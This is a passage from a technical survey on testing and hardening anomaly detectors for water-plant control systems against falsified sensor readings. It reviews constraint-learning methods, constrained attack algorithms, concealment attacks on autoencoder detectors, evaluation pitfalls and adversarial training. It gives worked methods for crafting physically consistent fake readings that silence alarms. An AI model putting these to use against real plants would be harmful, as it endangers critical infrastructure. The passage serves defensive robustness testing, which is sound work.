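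Sheatsley and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off in terms of soundness and completeness. A set of rules is sound if every input it accepts obeys the true constraints, and complete if it accepts every input that obeys them. Sheatsley and colleagues sort continuous values into bins. Each part of a rule can then name a set of bins, as in "the flow is in bin 1 or 2", and a number $k$ limits how many bins one part can name. With the largest $k$, the algorithm can write rules that each exclude a single combination of values, so it ends up excluding every combination that is absent from the training data. The resulting set is sound, but only because it has memorised the data, and it would reject any operating state the plant has not been in before. A smaller $k$ allows fewer candidate rules, so the final set has fewer rules and accepts more inputs, including some that break the true constraints.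 Sheatsley and colleagues chose $k = 1$, which gives the attacker the most inputs to choose from.

Tests of the learned rules used records of network traffic and features of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard gradient attack broke the rules. When a solver altered a few features to make the examples obey the rules, accuracy recovered by up to 34%.

The second figure favours the defence because Sheatsley and colleagues counted an example as correctly classified if it still broke a rule after the repair. This assumes that the system rejects invalid inputs. On the phishing data, the solver could not repair about 40% of the standard attack's examples. Much of the apparent protection came from using an attack that ignored the constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time, and the solver could repair almost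 all of its rule-breaking examples. After ten steps, at most 10% of this attack's examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% of the standard attack's.

The numbers may also not carry over well to sensors. Network protocols have strict, discrete rules, whereas a flow balance relies on continuous, noisy measurements. The algorithm assumes noise-free data, so a single bad record can make it discard a true rule. On held-out data, 1.7% of the genuine traffic records broke a rule. At one record a second, as in SWaT, that rate would produce nearly 1,500 false violations a day. Sheatsley and colleagues first cut their data to 10 or 11 features, because the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. At the speed they measured, processing a single record of SWaT's 51 readings would take about eight years, even if each reading had only two possible values.

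### Linear relations from the null space

For continuous readings, it is more practical to search for linear relations. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, did this for SWaT and WADI. They put normal records into a matrix $X$, one record per row, and looked for a vector $c$ such that

$$Xc \approx 0.$$

Vectors that satisfy this exactly make up the null space of $X$. For example, if each record contains three flows at a junction and the first always equals the sum of the other two, then $c = (1, -1, -1)$ is such a vector. The search requires no knowledge of the plant. The product $x \cdot c$ averaged about 0.01 for normal test records and 0.17 for anomalous ones on SWaT, and 0.01 and 0.23 on WADI. The attacks therefore disturbed a relationship that approximately held during normal operation.

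A null-space vector may not represent a physical law. Any channel that stays at zero throughout the recording gives a perfect null-space vector, and Nijsse and colleagues found four alarm channels in WADI that never changed. Two valves that always happened to open together would give another.

Nishad and colleagues weakened the result further by adding the basis vectors of the null space into a single vector $c$, so an imbalance of +5 in one relation can cancel an imbalance of −5 in another. They required only that $x \cdot c$ stay below its normal mean plus one standard deviation, with no lower limit, so a large negative imbalance passes. If the normal values follow a bell curve, about 16% of genuine records exceed the upper limit. This was the only constraint in their attacks on SWaT and WADI, so the success rates they report are not evidence about attacks that satisfy real mass balances.

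Narasimhan and Bhatt show how to do the search more carefully using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and least. A physical balance appears as a direction with almost no variation apart from noise. In their simulation of six flows, they took 1,000 noisy samples, divided each reading by the standard deviation of its noise, and computed the singular values, which measure the variation in each direction. These were 263, 21.8, 1.05, 1.04, 1.01 and 0.98. The last four are close to 1, the level of pure noise, so the method correctly finds four constraints.

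Dividing by the noise is essential. Suppose the true pressure varies by 0.2 bar and its sensor has noise of 0.01 bar, while each flow meter in a balance has noise of 0.5 litres a second. In the raw numbers, the pressure varies less than the balance, so PCA would mistake "the pressure is constant" for the constraint. After scaling, the pressure varies by 20 noise units and the balance by 1. If the noise is unknown, an iterative version of the method estimates it together with the constraints. In the same simulation, this version was about as accurate as the one with known noise.

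The method recovers the four balances only as mixtures, $\hat{A} = QA$, where each row of $A$ is a true balance and $Q$ is an unknown matrix that combines them. The readings that satisfy all the mixtures exactly are the same ones that satisfy all the true balances. However, the mixing affects setting tolerances and tracing alarms, because a large residual in a mixture of four balances does not identify a particular pipe.

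The data must also come from sufficiently different operating states. In the simulation, the two independent flows varied separately. If they had always risen and fallen in proportion, there would have been five small singular values, and even more data of the same sort would not have shown that the fifth came from how the system was operated rather than from a physical law.

### Relations proposed by a language model

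A language model can suggest physically meaningful relations from a plant's documentation, and a test on data can then remove the wrong ones. Abshari and colleagues gave the SWaT and WADI documents to five language models and asked for equations with the coefficients left open, which produced 80 different candidates for SWaT and 74 for WADI. They then scored how strongly the two sides of each equation depended on each other in the recordings, and split the scores into a high and a low group. Keeping the high group left 38 relations for SWaT and 12 for WADI.

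Some of the SWaT candidates show what this test can and cannot do. In the labels, FIT means flow, LIT level, PIT pressure, AIT a chemical analyser and P a pump. The cut-off was about 0.38.

| Proposed relation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FIT401 = c · FIT501 | 0.966 | Kept |
| AIT402 = c · FIT401 | 0.602 | Kept |
| FIT501 = FIT502 + FIT503 + FIT504 | 0.448 | Kept |
| FIT502 = c · (PIT501 − PIT502) | 0.210 | Rejected |
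| Rate of change of LIT101 = c · P102 | No link | Rejected |

The third relation, a mass balance, scored lower than the second, which makes a chemical reading proportional to a flow even though no conservation law requires this. Nijsse and colleagues excluded the chemical analysers when they trained their detector on SWaT, because the normal level of these readings shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. The fourth relation, in which a pressure difference drives a flow, failed even though it makes physical sense. A likely explanation is that the score measures how much two quantities move together, so even an exact balance can score low if the flows are nearly steady.

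The last row concerns SWaT's standby pump, P102. Abshari and colleagues concluded that it was redundant and related the tank level to P101 alone. But a standby pump's effect doesn't show in a recording where it hardly runs. Without P102, the relation describes only how the plant usually operates, like the one that attack 34 exposed.

Leaving the coefficients open can also hide some attacks. Abshari and colleagues refit them continually, so slow drift causes no false alarms. But if an attacker reported all flows 30% too high, a refitted tank balance could still hold with smaller coefficients, except around the moment the attack starts. Nijsse and colleagues created falsified data of this kind, and their relations, which have fixed coefficients, flagged 27% to 99% of the records.

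The PIA study of November 2026, whose checks did much better than learned detectors on the BATADAL attacks, used a stricter test. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues used a language model as an agent that proposes a relation, receives test results and revises it. A program fits each candidate's coefficients on one part of the normal data and evaluates them on another. It reports how much variation the relation explains, how often it raises false alarms and whether its largest residuals have grown, which is a sign of drift. It also shifts each reading by half a standard deviation and reports how often the relation detects the shift. The agent submits between 4 and 24 relations at the end. With Claude Opus 5.5, a session took a little over three minutes.

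Testing on data mattered more than knowing the plant. Agents given only the plant description did much worse, while agents given the data, a one-sentence description and anonymous signal names did well. With this reduced description, Opus's F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.858, and that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.731 to 0.842. These results also make it less likely that the models relied on having memorised BATADAL, which has been public since 2018. The full description did help Opus trace alarms. With it, Opus linked every detected test attack to the right component, compared with 71% without it.

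PIA is still limited by its data. A relation that held throughout the normal year passes even if physics doesn't require it. The artificial shifts also change only one reading at a time, whereas a capable attacker changes several together.

None of the three sources is sufficient alone. Engineering equations provide the best reasons to believe a relation, and data provide the coefficients and expose mistakes. A language model makes drawing up candidate relations much less work, which removes the main objection to writing physical checks for every plant. An engineer may be able to explain what enforces each relation that survives. If the answer is unclear, a test on the plant can sometimes settle it, such as running on the standby pump for a day.

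### How far a constraint holds an attacker back

Even a true constraint may not protect a particular model. A small example shows why. One pipe splits into two, and the meters read $q = (10, 6, 4)$ litres a second, which satisfies the balance $q_1 - q_2 - q_3 = 0$. A model raises an alarm when the score

$$q_1 - q_2 - 2.8$$

is above zero. Its weights are $w = (1, -1, 0)$, and the score is now 1.2. The attacker wants the smallest change $r$ that brings it down to zero, measured in straight-line distance. This is a simple case of the problem that Nishad and colleagues pose in general, which is to find the smallest change that alters the model's answer and satisfies the constraints.

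| What the attacker must respect | Smallest change to $(q_1, q_2, q_3)$ | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, +0.6, 0) | 0.849 |
| Exact balance | (−0.6, +0.6, −1.2) | 1.470 |
| Balance within a tolerance of 0.3 | (−0.6, +0.6, −0.9) | 1.237 |
| Exact balance, access to $q_2$ and $q_3$ only | (0, +1.2, −1.2) | 1.697 |
| Balance within 0.3, access to $q_1$ only | None | Impossible |

In the last case, the attacker would have to lower $q_1$ by 1.2, which creates an imbalance four times the tolerance.

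The general rule follows in a few steps. Write the constraints as $Aq = 0$, with one row of $A$ for each independent balance; here $A = (1, -1, -1)$. A change keeps the balances if $Ar = 0$. (The undetectable injections $Hc$ in a power grid are changes of this kind.) The matrix

$$P = I - A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} A$$

projects any change onto those that keep the balances, so an allowed change satisfies $r = Pr$. Because $P$ is symmetric, the effect on the score is

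$$w \cdot r = w \cdot Pr = (Pw) \cdot r.$$

To cancel a score of $s$, the attacker needs $(Pw) \cdot r = -s$. The product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so $s \leq \|Pw\| \, \|r\|$, and therefore

$$\|r\| \geq \frac{s}{\|Pw\|}.$$

The attacker reaches this minimum by choosing $r$ in the direction opposite to $Pw$. In the example, $Pw = (1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$, which has length 0.816, so the minimum distance is $1.2 / 0.816 = 1.470$. Without the constraint, it is $s / \|w\| = 1.2 / 1.414 = 0.849$.

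The same rule covers limits on access, since each reading the attacker cannot change adds a row to $A$. A tolerance $\tau$ lets the attacker make part of the change in the direction the balance would forbid. For a single balance, the distance becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\|A\|^2} + \frac{\left(s - \tau |A \cdot w| / \|A\|^2\right)^2}{\|Pw\|^2}},$$

which gives 1.237 for $\tau = 0.3$. At $\tau = 1.2$ the distance is back to 0.849, and any wider tolerance makes the balance irrelevant to this attack.

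How much a constraint helps thus depends on the model's weights. If an alarm compares the two outflows, with $w = (0, 1, -1)$, the attacker can lower one and raise the other by the same amount without changing the total. Here $Pw = w$, and the balance gives no protection. If instead $w = (1, -1, -1)$, then $Pw = 0$ and no balanced change can silence the alarm. But this model gives all balanced readings the same score, so it only checks the balance again.

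In the original example, the balance requires $q_1 - q_2$ to equal $q_3$. When the readings balance, the alarm therefore depends only on $q_3$, and an attacker who has to satisfy the balance exactly must lower $q_3$ by 1.2, whatever else changes. Protecting that one meter would block the attack, which is easy to miss from the weights alone because the model gives $q_3$ a weight of zero.

For a neural network, $w$ is the gradient of the score at the current readings, so the rule is an approximation that gets worse for larger changes, and $w$ has to be recomputed after retraining. A longer distance hinders an attacker only if something detects large changes, because an attacker who can write any value to a meter can write 2.8 as easily as 3.9.

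For the same reason, the distance should be in units of noise. The lengths in the table give a change of 0.5 the same weight on every meter, however noisy the meter is. Suppose the first meter has noise of 0.5 litres a second and the other two have noise of 0.1. Dividing each reading by its noise multiplies the corresponding entries of $w$ and $A$ by the same noise, which gives $w = (0.5, -0.1, 0)$ and $A = (0.5, -0.1, -0.1)$. The smallest unconstrained change is now 2.4 noise units long, and the smallest balanced one is 12.2. The balance makes the attack about five times as long, compared with 1.7 times in the original units, because the attacker still has to lower $q_3$ by 1.2, which is now twelve times that meter's noise. When noise is correlated between meters, for example because they share a power supply, Narasimhan and Bhatt scale by the full covariance matrix instead of separate standard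 deviations.

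## Testing a model with falsified readings that satisfy the constraints

When the alarm is linear and the readings must satisfy a single balance equation, a formula gives the smallest change that silences the alarm. Neural networks have no such formula, so a tester has to search for the change with an attack algorithm. A successful search proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have been too weak to find a change that works.

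### What counts as a successful attack

Nishad and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+d) \leq b, \quad y \cdot f(x+d) < 0.$$

Here $x$ holds the true readings, $d$ is the change, and $y$ is the right label, +1 or −1. The sign of $f$ is the model's label, so the product of $y$ and $f$ is negative when the model is wrong. Each row of $g$ is a constraint, and $b$ holds the limits. A flow balance with a tolerance takes two rows, one for the upper limit and one for the lower. An access budget adds $d_i = 0$ for every reading the attacker cannot change. If a constraint links different moments, $x$ has to be a window of consecutive records. Otherwise the search could pick false readings for each second separately, and the reported tank level might jump from one second to the next.

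Testers usually fix a maximum length $\epsilon$ for $d$, run the search on many inputs and report the attack success rate. An input counts as a success only if the changed readings fool the model, satisfy every constraint and stay within $\epsilon$. All three conditions are worth checking with code separate from the attack's. The measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate because a better search could find more successes, and only a proof can establish an upper bound.

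If the search for falsified readings starts from readings taken during an attack, success means that the model misses the attack, whereas success from normal readings means only a false alarm.

### Four ways to search

The standard attack from image recognition is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small gradient steps and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$. It ignores any relations that the inputs must obey. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, tried it on a detector of botnet traffic whose inputs obey 360 relations. PGD fooled the detector on every input, but none of its examples satisfied the relations. After a solver repaired all the examples to satisfy them, none fooled the detector.

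Repairing falsified readings so that they satisfy the constraints can undo an attack, as the earlier example with three flow meters shows. The meters read $(10, 6, 4)$, the balance is $q_1 = q_2 + q_3$, and the alarm score is $q_1 - q_2 - 2.8$. Following the gradient gives $(9.4, 6.6, 4)$, which brings the score to zero but breaks the balance. If the repair recomputes $q_1$ as $q_2 + q_3$, then $q_1$ becomes 10.6 and the score returns to 1.2. Repeating the two steps does not help, because $q_3$ never changes. If the repair instead solves the same balance for $q_3$, then $q_3$ becomes 2.8, the score stays at zero, and the attack succeeds.

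*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) builds linear constraints into the search for falsified readings. The method divides the readings into independent ones and dependent ones, which the constraints determine from the independent ones, so every candidate satisfies the constraints. It also models an attacker who cannot see the readings from sensors outside their control. The attacker samples plausible values for these readings from similar data and looks for one change that works for most of the samples. Nishad and colleagues point out that the method cannot handle nonlinear constraints, and that the gradients from different samples often conflict, which makes the search swing back and forth.

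MoEvA2, the method Simonetto and colleagues propose, scores each candidate input on the model's confidence in the right answer, the distance from the original input, and the total constraint violation. For an equation, the violation is the absolute difference between its two sides. The search starts with many copies of the original input, which already satisfies the constraints. In each generation it mixes and randomly alters the candidates, then keeps those that no other candidate beats on all three measures. MoEvA2 made the botnet detector misclassify 100% of inputs while satisfying every relation. It is slow, but it needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient.

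A gradient search can include constraints by subtracting the total violation from the loss it maximises. The first version of this, C-PGD, succeeded on only 9.85% of inputs in a loan-approval task where MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48%. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced an improved version, CAPGD, which halves the step size when progress stalls, carries some momentum from one step to the next, repairs any violated equations at every step, and starts once from the original input and once from a random point nearby. The random start may help with the problem in the pipe example, because it moves $q_3$ by chance.

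A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. One model for spotting phishing addresses kept 91.9% accuracy under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD, but on botnet traffic CAPGD fooled none of the five models tested. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy therefore combined the two kinds of search in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 on the inputs that CAPGD fails to break. CAPGD broke 477 inputs that no other search in the comparison could, and MoEvA2 broke 953 such inputs. A tester using any set of attacks can likewise count an input as vulnerable if at least one of them succeeds.

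The fourth method is the augmented Lagrangian of Nishad and colleagues. For one constraint with violation $v(d)$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 + \lambda\, v(d) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, v(d)^2$$

and after each step updates the multiplier $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \rho\, v(d)$. The requirement to fool the model gets the same pair of terms. The multiplier keeps growing while the violation lasts, so the pressure to remove it builds up.

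Suppose the search on the pipe example must bring the score to exactly zero, with only a penalty of weight $\rho$ to discourage imbalance. The best solution leaves an imbalance of $1.2/(1+\rho)$ litres a second, which is 0.6 for $\rho = 1$ and stays above zero however large $\rho$ is. With the multiplier and the same $\rho$, the imbalance halves at every update, to 0.3, 0.15 and so on, if the search finds the exact minimum between updates. Nishad and colleagues take a single gradient step between updates instead, so their search approaches the constraint more gradually.

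| Search | How it satisfies constraints | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ConAML | Computes the dependent readings from the independent ones | Linear constraints only |
| MoEvA2 | Minimises the violation alongside confidence and distance | Slow |
| CAPGD | Subtracts a penalty and repairs equations at each step | Fails when constraints are many or complex |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Raises a multiplier while the violation lasts | Needs differentiable constraints and model |

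### Results on SWaT and WADI

Nishad and colleagues compared their method with PGD and MoEvA2 on the two water testbeds. The targets were neural networks trained on labelled normal and attack records. The attacker knew everything about the model and could change every reading, but the Euclidean length of the total change to a record could be at most 0.4. This limit allows a change of 0.4 in one reading or 0.056 in each of SWaT's 51 readings. A typical SWaT record has a length of 4.63. The researchers gave each method 300 iterations, then retested the two constraint-aware methods with a larger budget.

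| Attack | Budget | Success on SWaT | Success on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 300 iterations | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| MoEvA2 | 300 iterations, population of 64 | 89.0% | 3.8% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 300 iterations | 91.2% | 25.6% |
| MoEvA2 | 625 iterations, population of 640 | 90.0% | 28.0% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 625 iterations | 90.4% | 28.8% |

On WADI, MoEvA2 succeeded about seven times as often with a larger search budget as with the small one. The model was the same, so its apparent robustness to PGD and small-budget MoEvA2 came almost entirely from the weakness of those tests. A tester who ran only PGD would report that the model withstood 99% of attacks, and small-budget MoEvA2 would seem to confirm this, even though MoEvA2 takes the constraints into account and has a good record elsewhere.

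On SWaT, the two constraint-aware methods perform about equally well. The augmented Lagrangian method's rate fell slightly with the larger budget, so differences of a point or two mean little. Its advantage is speed, which matters to a defender who wants to test thousands of inputs after each retraining. At the reported time per iteration, its larger search took under four seconds per input, while MoEvA2's took about six minutes.

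Nishad and colleagues also looked for a single change that works on many inputs, as ConAML does. They computed it from 400 normal records and tested it on 3,000 others. Their method caused false alarms on 49.6% of these on SWaT and 12.2% on WADI, compared with 10.7% and 1.1% for ConAML.

The only constraint on either testbed was the one-sided inequality that Nishad and colleagues had learned from normal data. This inequality is much more lenient than a real mass balance. PGD's result on SWaT is consistent with this, since PGD ignored the constraint but still satisfied it on at least 32.8% of the inputs.

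The test also let the attacker report impossible equipment states. SWaT's 51 values include 27 actuator states, which are whole numbers, but the constraint did not require them to stay whole. An example could therefore count as a success even if it reported a pump as 97% on. Nishad and colleagues do not state whether they started from normal or attack records for the results in the table, so some or all of the successes may be false alarms.

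Stricter constraints would probably lower the success rates, but the plant's meters limit how strict the constraints can be. On WADI, unmetered consumer demand rules out a reliable mass balance, and the relations that Nijsse and colleagues found covered only 3 of 14 attacks. A low success rate on WADI is therefore unlikely to be due to the physical constraints.

### Hiding attacks from anomaly detectors

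The networks in those tests learned from labelled attacks, which utilities rarely have. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors that learn only from normal data. The attacker has already disturbed the process and changes the reported readings so that the reconstruction error falls below the alarm threshold. The measure was recall, the share of attack records that the detector flags.

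The study compared three attackers. The first replays readings from an earlier day. The second knows the detector and changes one reading at a time, always choosing the one with the largest reconstruction error. The third knows only that the detector uses deep learning. It trains its own autoencoder on intercepted normal data and passes the disturbed readings through it to make them look normal.

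| Attacker, with access to all readings | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Knows the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Own autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Which attack works best depends on how many readings the attacker can change. On BATADAL, an attacker who could replay only some of the 43 readings usually raised the detector's recall above its original level, because the replayed readings disagreed with the current ones. Replay needed about 40 readings to work. A tester who tried only partial replay would conclude that the detector becomes more reliable under attack. On WADI, the attacker who knew the detector reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of 82 readings.

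Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed, with 62 sensors and a reading every 10 seconds. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. The autoencoder computed the false readings in milliseconds, fast enough for a live attack.

None of the three attackers checked physical constraints. The second kept each reading within its normal range, and the third relied on correlations it had learned. Li and colleagues note that the resulting readings may violate physical constraints. The study therefore shows that these detectors had not learned enough physics to resist the attacks, but it does not show how well a separate balance check would detect them.

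In a follow-up, *No Need to Know Physics*, Alessandro Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer tried even cruder signals on four detectors of other kinds. Replacing a sensor's readings with their average reduced one detector's recall from 0.28 to zero. The recall of another, which checks learned rules between readings, fell from 0.47 to 0.0005, because many of its rules apply only when something changes and every reading was constant. The researchers had to reimplement this detector and could match its published performance only on BATADAL, so the exact figures may not hold for the original.

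The fourth detector withstood constants and random noise. Its input is three simulated readings and their values 100 time steps later, so a false signal has to be consistent with both the other sensors and its own earlier values. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either kind of comparison, at least one of the crude signals reduced recall to zero. Replaying all three readings defeated the full version. They did not test it against optimised attacks.

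Later attacks are better at keeping falsified readings physically consistent. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*. One, called SAAs, searches only among physically consistent combinations of readings, because detectors that compare sensors reject inconsistent ones. Another, G-DCAP, learns the constraints as a graph and spreads each change through that graph.

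In a newer study on real equipment, *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) attacked a liquid-mixing process with an industrial controller, guarded by five kinds of neural-network detector. An attacker without knowledge of the detectors reduced recall by 17 to 28%, depending on the detector. An attacker with full knowledge reduced it by up to 99.95%. The study left out detectors based on physical invariants, so it too provides little evidence of what physical constraints would add.

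### Errors that make a model look robust

Six errors are common enough to look for in any robustness claim. Most leave a sign in the published results.

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who does not adapt | The attacks ignore the defence | Include the defence in the attack's objective |
| Masked gradients | Gradient attacks fail where other searches succeed | Add a search without gradients |
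| Too few iterations | Success is still rising at the largest budget | Increase the budget until success levels off |
| Miscounted infeasible examples | Success collapses once constraints count | Report how many examples fool the model, how many are feasible, and how many are both |
| Random data splits | Near-perfect accuracy on attack records | Keep each attack entirely in training or in test data |
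| Simulation only | Tolerances close to zero | Set tolerances on real recordings |

An adaptive attacker optimises against everything that could raise an alarm. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues test such an attacker on a model that estimates pedestrian flows from street counters. Their alarm score combines the forecast error with the violation of flow conservation, and the attacker optimises directly through both. They also set every detector they compare to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a detector can look robust simply because it raises more alarms.

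Testing with random perturbations is no substitute for searching for the most harmful ones. In a linear model with 51 inputs, a random change typically moves the score only about a seventh as far as the most effective change of the same length (one over the square root of 51). *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) uses a more informative set of four directions on data from a hydraulic test rig: a random one, the most harmful one, the one least visible to the detector, and one that weighs harm against visibility.

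Gradients are useless when the output of part of the system is constant or jumps. For example, a small change in a reading almost never affects an alarm that requires three consecutive readings above a threshold. The tester can instead attack the continuous score behind the alarm, then check whether the real alarm goes off.

A defence can mask gradients unintentionally. Simonetto and colleagues added features to their models that each record whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. The attacker had to keep the new features consistent with the existing ones. On the loan data, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, but MoEvA2's was still 80.43%, so testing with C-PGD alone would have overstated the protection. On botnet traffic, MoEvA2's success rate also fell to zero, from 100%. This result is harder to interpret because the new features follow from the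 existing ones and so rule out no combination of them. The model may have become more robust, or the search may have become harder.

The search budget can matter more than the perturbation limit. In their tests on botnet traffic, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found that raising $\epsilon$ or taking more gradient steps made little difference. Doubling the MoEvA2 attack's iterations to 200 brought two models below 40% accuracy, though one had kept 94% in the original test. At 1,000 iterations, both fell to zero. Two other models still resisted the attack at 1,000 iterations, which is better evidence of robustness, though not proof. When a larger $\epsilon$ does not help the attacker, the search is a likely bottleneck, since every change allowed before is still allowed.

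A constraint check can look like a complete defence if infeasible examples are counted as failed attacks even when the attack ignored the constraints. On the botnet detector, adding such a check would cut PGD's success from 100% to zero, but MoEvA2, which searches for feasible examples, would still succeed on every input. It is reasonable to count an infeasible example as a failed attack only if the attack tried to make it feasible.

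Testing requires extra care when a model takes summaries of a signal rather than raw readings. For example, a signal's mean and standard deviation determine its root mean square, so an attack that changes the three separately produces summaries that no signal could have. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* avoids this by applying the change to the sensor channel and recomputing all the summaries.

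Random data splits are a problem because consecutive sensor records are almost identical. If 70% of records are randomly assigned to training, there is a 91% chance that the record just before or just after a given test record is among them. The model can then recognise a particular attack without having learned anything that would help it detect another. Nishad and colleagues do not describe how they split their data, but their three sets contain almost exactly 70%, 15% and 15% of both normal and attack records, as a random split would produce. Their classifier missed only about 11% of attack records on SWaT and 4% on WADI. The hydraulic-rig study splits its data into contiguous blocks instead. Leaving out one whole attack at a time is even stricter for plant recordings with few attacks.

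Simulation can favour either the defender or the attacker. It helps the defender by allowing tighter tolerances than a real plant would. Li and colleagues, for example, tested ConAML only in simulation, so their results do not show how much more freedom real noise would give the attacker to alter readings. But a simulated attacker can also take as long as necessary. In the tests by Erba and colleagues, the attacker who knew the detector needed an average of 0.6 seconds per record for WADI, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The plant produces a record every second, so some of the false readings would have arrived too late.

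## Adversarial training on physically possible perturbations

Falsified readings that fool a model can also serve as training data. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the change that causes the largest error within a size limit. A designer who knows the plant's physical constraints can restrict the search to changes that satisfy them, so the model only has to withstand readings that would pass a consistency check. This restriction adds little computation when the constraints are linear, but there is hardly any evidence that it makes a model more robust than ordinary adversarial training does.

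### The algorithm

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, only the inner search changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{r \in F(x)} L(f_\theta(x+r), y) \right].$$

Here $F(x)$ contains every change $r$ that has norm at most $\delta$, alters only readings within the access budget, and keeps $x + r$ within the tolerance of every constraint. Training then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of records, or of windows of consecutive records if a constraint links different moments.
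2. For each record, choose which readings the attacker controls, such as everything on one controller.
3. Compute how the loss responds to each of these readings, and take a small step that increases it.
4. Bring the result back into the feasible set and within the size limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically 5 to 20 times, and keep the feasible candidate with the highest loss.
6. Update the model's parameters to reduce the loss on these candidates, and usually on some clean records too.
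7. Draw the next batch and search again, because the update has changed which perturbation is worst.

A perturbed record keeps its original label, so a record from an overflow is still labelled an attack after the search has made it look normal. An autoencoder trains without labels, so its designers perturb normal records and train it to reconstruct the unperturbed versions.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two variants of adversarial training that take less computation. Adversarial retraining generates the perturbed examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. It also works for decision trees and random forests, but the examples target the model as it was before retraining. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and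 switches to perturbed examples for the last few passes through the data.

### Repair or penalty

For linear balances, step 4 only requires multiplying each search step by the projection matrix $P$, which removes the part that would violate a balance and adds almost no computation. If the constraints have tolerances, the search needs to correct only the residuals that exceed them.

Nonlinear constraints are harder. One way to handle them is to subtract a penalty from the loss during gradient search, as Simonetto and colleagues do. For an inequality, the penalty is the amount by which the readings exceed the limit. They add the penalties if two conditions must both hold, and use the smaller one if either condition is enough. This method handles almost any rule but does not guarantee a feasible result. Each constraint also adds its own gradient, and these gradients can point in different directions.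 Simonetto and colleagues blame this for the complete failure of their gradient search on botnet traffic, which has 360 constraints.

Repairing invalid examples gives a firmer guarantee that they satisfy the constraints, but takes more computation. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on models that use tabular data, uses a solver where necessary to move invalid examples onto constraints learned from the data. The FENCE attack, which Dyrmishi and colleagues use, avoids repair by changing the most influential input and recomputing the inputs tied to it. In a water plant, this would mean changing a flow and then recalculating the tank level that depends on it.

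A physically impossible example is useless in a robustness test, but may still help in training if it makes the model more robust. A penalty that leaves a small imbalance is therefore more acceptable in training than in testing.

### The three-flow example

In the earlier alarm example, the meters read $(10, 6, 4)$ litres a second, the balance is $q_1 = q_2 + q_3$, and the score is $q_1 - q_2 - 2.8 = 1.2$. The alarm stops when the score reaches zero, so the model's margin is 1.2. With a size limit of 0.5, the worst perturbation depends on the constraints placed on the search.

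| Search | Worst readings | Margin lost | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (9.65, 6.35, 4.00) | 0.707 | 0.493 |
| Balance within 0.3 | (9.71, 6.29, 3.72) | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| Exact balance | (9.80, 6.20, 3.59) | 0.408 | 0.792 |

The loss is $0.5\|w\|$ without the constraint and $0.5\|Pw\|$ with the exact balance. Constrained training therefore requires less robustness from the model, and may reduce accuracy on clean data by less.

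However, a linear model can close this gap without being given the balance. In every clean record, $q_1 - q_2$ equals $q_3$, so the weights $(1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$ give the same score as $(1, -1, 0)$. They are also shorter (length 0.816), so ordinary adversarial training selects them over $(1, -1, 0)$. Even an attacker who ignores the balance can then remove only 0.408 of the margin. The same is true of any linear model whose clean data balance exactly, since replacing $w$ by $Pw$ leaves every clean score unchanged and never makes the weights longer. In this idealised case, adding the balance to adversarial training therefore brings no benefit.

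Noisy data weaken this argument, and a neural network may not find an equivalent solution. Limits on the attacker's access also matter, because clean data do not show which meters are safe. If the attacker cannot reach the third meter, constrained training can use that meter alone, with weights $(0, 0, 1)$, so changes to the other two cannot affect the alarm. Ordinary training still gives $(1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$, which lets an attacker who ignores the balance remove 0.236 of the margin through the first two meters.

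Training only on exactly balanced perturbations does not guarantee robustness to readings that break the balance. For example, the weights $(11, -11, -10)$ give the right score on every balanced record and do as well as the original weights under constrained training. Yet a change of only 0.065 litres a second now silences the alarm. This change leaves an imbalance of about 0.11, which a run-time check with a tolerance of 0.3 would accept. If the search for perturbations also allows this tolerance, the worst loss of margin for these weights is 3.58, and training disfavours them. Noise in the training data would also make them less likely to be chosen. The search should therefore use tolerances at least as wide as those of the run-time check, so that the check rejects any imbalance outside the range searched in training.

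### Choosing the budget and the mix

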